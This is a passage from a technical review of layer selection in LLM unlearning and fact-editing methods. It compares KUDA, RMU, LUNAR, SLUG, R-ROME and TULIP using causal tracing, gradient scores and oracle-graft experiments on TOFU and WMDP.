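Fang and colleagues say that tracing the forget set itself, rather than general facts, would be ideal but too slow. On Zephyr-7B-Beta, tracing takes 2 hours and 10 minutes, while the rest of an unlearning pass takes about 18 minutes, including collecting the keys of retained text and calculating the projection. Tracing for every request would make each pass about eight times as long.

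Tracing could be faster if it used only a sample of each forget set, which looks practical. Choe and colleagues traced only 100 facts per model, and at KUDA's speed, 100 prompts would take about 13 minutes on Zephyr.

Fang and colleagues also traced questions about the Harry Potter books and about BBC News articles published after August 2023, to check that general facts are a fair substitute. The feed-forward scores had a similar pattern on all three datasets, with the strongest effects mostly in the early layers. The researchers conclude that different kinds of factual knowledge are stored in similar places.

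This is reasonable evidence for a shared region, but weaker evidence for reusing the same four layers. Fang and colleagues compare the patterns visually and give no measure of similarity. Patterns that look alike can still lead to different choices, because changing one or two candidates can move the selection window. Running the window search on each set of scores would show whether it returns the same layers.

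The question preparation may also have made the patterns more alike, because adding noise to a name and scoring the first informative token makes an ordinary question resemble a fact that links a subject to an object. The comparison leaves out the hazardous material in WMDP and the invented authors in TOFU.

### Does fine-tuning move knowledge to higher layers?

The MUSE and TOFU models learned their target material through fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, whereas models learn most general facts during their main training. If fine-tuning stores knowledge in different layers, tracing general facts could cause KUDA to select the wrong layers.

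Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *L2-LoRA*, found a shift of this kind. They traced Llama2-7B and several fine-tuned versions of it on mathematics, code and commonsense reasoning. The effects were concentrated in the lower layers of the original model, but the fine-tuned versions had more of the effect in higher layers on the same kinds of task.

Their measurement differs from KUDA's in several ways. They add noise to randomly chosen tokens and restore hidden states instead of feed-forward outputs. They also score the whole correct output, adding up the change in probability over its T tokens:

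IE(l) = Σ_t [P_restored(y_t) − P_corrupted(y_t)]

They then express each layer's average as a share of the total across layers, so a higher layer's share can rise just because effects in lower layers have shrunk.

A second experiment fine-tuned one layer at a time on mathematics problems, using small trainable additions to frozen weights. Training a higher layer improved mathematics performance more and harmed general question answering less than training a lower one. These results show where training is effective when it can change only one layer, but not where it puts new knowledge when it can change them all.

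These results are only indirect evidence about KUDA, because solving a mathematics problem is very different from recalling a fact. The limited evidence on newly taught facts points the other way. The OLMo models that Agrawal and Huang traced had memorised invented personal details in a separate round of training, and the strongest effects were still in the lowest layers. Their trace restored hidden states, which favours low layers, but so did the trace that showed an upward shift.

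KUDA's own traces of the Harry Potter and BBC questions are more relevant. Fang and colleagues don't name the model they traced, but a model that had never seen the BBC articles would have answered few of the questions about them correctly, leaving little to trace. If the model had learned the articles through fine-tuning, the early layers still mattered most for recalling newly taught facts. A stronger test would trace one model's feed-forward layers on both old and newly taught facts.

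Zhang and colleagues don't depend on tracing every model either. Their fine-tuning method protects each layer according to the amount of general knowledge that tracing finds in it, but they replace the measured scores with a fixed schedule to save time. Protection is full in the bottom third of the layers, falls through the middle third, and reaches its minimum in the top third.

### One layer for every edit

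Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, tested whether different facts need different layers. They edited each fact at every layer of a model using R-ROME, a more stable version of ROME, and recorded which layer worked best for each fact. They then compared these results with those from the single layer that had the best average. They call a layer "golden" if using it for every fact works about as well as choosing the best layer for each one.

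The table shows the rewrite accuracy for three of the paper's five datasets. Rewrite accuracy is the percentage of tokens in the new answer that the edited model predicts correctly. The first number in each cell is the accuracy with the best layer for each fact, and the second is the accuracy with the best single layer for all facts.

| Model | zsRE | WikiBio | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 100.0 / 99.9 | 89.0 / 82.6 | 100.0 / 98.7 |
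| LLaMA2-7B | 96.9 / 96.7 | 100.0 / 99.1 | 100.0 / 99.95 |
| Gemma3-12B | 99.97 / 97.6 | 93.0 / 85.4 | 100.0 / 100.0 |

The gaps are mostly small. In six of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, the difference wasn't statistically significant. The main exception is WikiBio, where GPT-2 XL and Gemma3 did between six and eight points worse with a fixed layer.

Even these gaps overstate what a practical method could gain by choosing a layer for each fact. The individual choices come from trying every edit and keeping the best result, while a practical method has to predict the layer beforehand and will sometimes be wrong.

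But a fixed layer can also succeed because almost any layer would work. On zsRE, three randomly chosen layers of LLaMA2-7B averaged 95.8% rewrite accuracy, against 96.3% for a layer that Datta and colleagues selected with their method. The choice of layer mattered more for rephrased questions, where the figures were 81.2% and 89.9%. In GPT-2 XL, the choice mattered even for the original wording, with random layers averaging 85.4% and the selected layer reaching 98.5%.

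The best fixed layer also depends on the data and the aim. For rewrite accuracy, the best layer in GPT-2 XL was between 15 and 19 on all five datasets, well inside the band that causal tracing found. It ranged from 4 to 19 in LLaMA2-7B and from 13 to 35 in Gemma3-12B. Some of these differences hardly matter. On CounterFact, for example, layer 8 of Gemma3 scored 99.4% and layer 35 scored 100%. But in GPT-2 XL, editing the last layer best preserved unrelated answers on every dataset, while editing layer 17 or 18 worked best for rephrased questions.

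This supports using one fixed layer to edit facts, but it is weaker evidence about unlearning, because an edit counts as successful here if the new answer appears, even if the old one is still recoverable.

### Choosing layers for each forget set

Several methods choose layers anew for each forget set, using information that a trace of general facts can't supply.

To choose RMU's layer, one unlearns at several candidate layers and keeps the one that best balances forgetting and general ability. This search measures the result of the update itself, whereas tracing measures only how activations affect recall. The result can also depend on details that tracing ignores, such as how strongly RMU pushes the hidden states. However, every candidate needs its own training run and evaluation.

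LUNAR, another unlearning method, teaches a model to respond to forget-set questions as it does to questions it can't or won't answer. According to Kim and colleagues, it uses the one layer that best produces such responses. At layer l, it calculates the direction

r(l) = average feed-forward output on declined prompts − average feed-forward output on the forget set

and retrains that layer's output matrix to shift forget-set outputs along r(l). The chosen layer is therefore one from which the model can easily be steered towards a refusal. It need not be where the model recalls the fact.

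Fang and colleagues object that choosing layers by refusal behaviour mixes the effects of attention and feed-forward layers. This criticism is fair if the aim is to find stored knowledge, but it matters less if the aim is to make the model refuse, since a layer can help with that without storing relevant knowledge.

FALCON uses mutual information to guide its choice of layers. If a layer's activations on forget-set text share little information with its activations on retain-set text, changing the forget-set activations should disturb the retain-set ones less. Causal tracing can't detect this overlap because it never compares the two sets.

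SLUG measures the overlap with gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would affect a loss. Cai, Tan and Asif (2025), in *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient*, give each layer two scores:

importance(l) = ‖forget gradient in layer l‖ / ‖weights of layer l‖

alignment(l) = cosine similarity of the forget and retain gradients in layer l

A good layer has high importance, so a small update has a large effect on the forget set, and low alignment, so the update has little effect on retained data. Suppose layer A has importance 0.9 and alignment 0.6, layer B has 0.7 and 0.1, and layer C has 0.5 and 0.3. SLUG drops C because B is better on both measures. It keeps A and B, since each is better than the other on one measure, and then looks for the layer that best balances the two measures.

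SLUG calculates the gradients once, then moves one layer's weights in a straight line, using a binary search to decide how far. Cai and colleagues tested it on models that work with images, including CLIP, which matches pictures with text. Unlearning a celebrity's identity reduced CLIP's accuracy on that person from 73.1% to zero. Accuracy on other celebrities fell from 61.4% to 58.3%, while accuracy on ordinary objects hardly changed. The methods in that comparison mostly update the whole model, so the result is better evidence for changing a single layer than for SLUG's way of choosing it. The tests also don't show how well the scores would work for facts in a language model.

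Datta and colleagues also use gradients for editing, but they look for high alignment instead of low. For each layer, they take the dot product of the gradients for the old and new answers. A large positive result means both answers depend strongly on that layer's weights, and in similar directions. This score, calculated on about a tenth of each dataset, usually led to better edits than causal tracing. On WikiBio in GPT-2 XL, rewrite accuracy rose from 68.9% to 74.8%, though the best single layer would have reached 82.6%.

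Calculating their score was also at least 30 times as fast as trying every layer, while causal tracing was sometimes no faster. The score can't be used for unlearning as it stands, because it requires new answers and a forget set has none. One could supply a refusal or a false answer, but the best layer might then depend on that choice.

### Grafting a fact into a model that never learned it

Kim and colleagues argue that even choosing one layer per forget set is too coarse. Their main evidence comes from two versions of Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned one, the target model, on all of TOFU's invented authors, and the other, the oracle, on all but the 5% to be forgotten, so the oracle is what perfect unlearning would produce.

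The experiment transfers a single hidden state from one model to the other:

1. Give both models a question about a forgotten author, along with the part of the correct answer that comes before the token to be predicted.
2. Save the target model's hidden state after layer l at the final position.
3. Run the oracle on the same text, but replace its hidden state at that layer and position with the saved one.
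4. Let the oracle's remaining layers finish, and check whether they predict the correct token.

On its own, the oracle predicted 61% of the answer tokens correctly, which is plausible because many tokens in an answer are ordinary words or repeat part of the question. With the grafted hidden state, it predicted all the answer tokens correctly.

The perfect score is less informative than it seems, because a graft after the last layer passes on a nearly finished prediction and should succeed no matter where the model stores the fact. It is more interesting that grafts also succeeded at intermediate layers. The hidden state at those layers already determined the answer, and the oracle's remaining layers could turn it into the right token without having learned the fact.

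This improves on causal tracing, in which the damaged model still has all its weights, so later layers may supply part of the fact after a restoration. The oracle's later layers can't do this, so the missing information has to come from the graft.

Kim and colleagues define a token's boundary as the earliest layer at which the graft succeeds and after which it never fails. If the graft fails up to layer 12, succeeds at 13, fails at 14 and succeeds from 15 onwards, the boundary is 15. They measured it for the 39% of tokens that the oracle couldn't predict on its own, and the boundary varied widely. They call the computation up to the boundary "formation" and the rest "readout", and argue that unlearning should disrupt only formation, since the oracle can also do the readout.

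### How TULIP uses the boundary

In practice there is no oracle, so TULIP estimates the boundary from the target model alone. It uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to an earlier hidden state to see which token that state would predict. The estimated boundary is the earliest layer from which the correct token ranks first through the final layer.

Kim and colleagues checked this estimate against the oracle and compared it with two alternatives, the tuned lens and the J-lens. The logit lens was best at separating hidden states before the true boundary from those after it. They suspect that the alternatives, which must be trained, learn to predict the token before the model itself has determined it.

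TULIP then changes the hidden state at the boundary. Let h be that hidden state after the model's usual final rescaling, and let w be the vector the model uses to score the correct token. The forgetting loss is

L_f = average of [(h · w) / (‖h‖ ‖w‖)]²

This is lowest when h and w are at right angles, so that the hidden state no longer raises or lowers the token's score. KUDA instead pushes the whole hidden state away from its original direction. TULIP also updates every layer up to the boundary, while KUDA changes only four output matrices. A second loss keeps hidden states on retained text close to their original values at every layer.

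On TOFU, Kim and colleagues compare the probabilities that the unlearned model and the oracle assign to correct answers relative to false ones. Forget quality is the p-value of a test for a difference between the two models. A value near 1 means the test found no sign of a difference. A model that forgets too much also scores badly, because it differs from the oracle. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three runs.

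| Share of authors forgotten | RMU | LUNAR | TULIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| 5% | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.72 |

TULIP also kept its score on retained knowledge at 0.94 or above. Models unlearned with TULIP often make mistakes similar to the oracle's. For example, when asked to name a geology author born in Karachi, the original model answers "Hina Ameen", while the oracle and the TULIP model both answer "Anaya Jehangir". TULIP's advantage was less consistent in smaller models. With 10% of the authors to forget, Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.16 with TULIP and 0.37 with LUNAR.

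On hazardous knowledge in Zephyr-7B-Beta, TULIP reduced accuracy to 37.0% in biology and 26.7% in cybersecurity, outperforming every method Kim and colleagues compared it with. They didn't include KUDA, which reduced accuracy to 32.0% and 26.5% on the same model in a similar setting, with harmless text on related subjects as the retain set. The comparison isn't fair because the studies differ in training data and procedure, but it does show that choosing layers more finely doesn't guarantee more forgetting.

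Kim and colleagues' RMU baseline may also be weak. RMU reduced biology accuracy only to 45.2% in their test, but to 33.2% in Fang and colleagues' version, which used related retain text. Kim and colleagues searched for RMU's layer between 20 and 25, much higher than the layers that KUDA found suitable in Zephyr.

TULIP's forgetting remained effective when the questions were rephrased, with a forget quality of 0.81. Storing each weight in only 4 bits reduced forget quality from 0.89 to 0.30. Kim and colleagues don't report whether further training brings the knowledge back, a test that similar methods have often failed.

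### Is it the choice of layer that helps?

Kim and colleagues applied TULIP's loss at one fixed layer for every token and repeated the experiment at different depths. Forget quality was highest near the second-to-last layer, but it was still lower than TULIP's. Applying the loss a fixed distance above or below each token's estimated boundary also made the results worse.

This need not contradict KUDA's finding that deep layers are a poor choice. A loss at a deep layer lets TULIP update every layer below it, including the early ones, while KUDA's deep selection changes only four deep layers. TULIP's loss also uses the vector for a particular output token, which suits hidden states that are already close to a prediction. The best fixed layer for TULIP may therefore be far from the best one for KUDA.

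They also moved other methods to the estimated boundaries without changing their losses:

| Method | Retained knowledge, original | Retained knowledge, at the boundary | Forget quality, original | Forget quality, at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.942 | 0.937 | 0.088 | 0.394 |
| NPO | 0.859 | 0.945 | 0.394 | 0.545 |
| SimNPO, a variant of NPO | 0.875 | 0.940 | 0.003 | 0.112 |

This is the best evidence that the choice of layer is useful beyond TULIP's own loss. But TULIP scored 0.997 at the same boundaries, so the loss also mattered a great deal.

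Each of these comparisons comes from a single run, with the same random seed that Kim and colleagues used to tune the methods. TULIP averaged 0.89 over three seeds, so its score on this seed overstates its typical performance. The advantage over a fixed layer looks real, but its size is uncertain.

### Why the boundary isn't a storage layer

TULIP's boundary and KUDA's feed-forward score measure different stages of recall. The boundary is the point where the next-token prediction from the final position's hidden state stops changing. That hidden state includes the output of both attention and feed-forward layers up to that point. The feed-forward score measures only the feed-forward layers' contribution, and in GPT-2 XL the most informative effects are at the subject's name.

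For the Space Needle prompt in GPT-2 XL, attention doesn't move the city to the last token until around layer 32. The final hidden state can't converge on "Seattle" before then, so the boundary would probably be well above the feed-forward layers that supplied the fact.

Boundaries can vary widely even if a model looks up all its facts in the same few layers. Attention may deliver one answer at an earlier layer than another, or a competing word may remain the top prediction through more layers. The boundary can also vary within a single name, because "Ameen" may be easy to predict once "Hina" is in the text. Kim and colleagues' finding that tokens become predictable at different depths is a good reason to vary where their loss applies, but it doesn't show that KUDA needs different feed-forward layers for different facts.

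Their oracle could help answer that question. One could graft a few neighbouring feed-forward outputs at the subject's name, rather than a whole hidden state at the end of the prompt, and record which layers let the oracle produce the missing fact. If the same layers worked for most of the forgotten facts, that would support KUDA's single choice much more strongly than similar-looking traces can.
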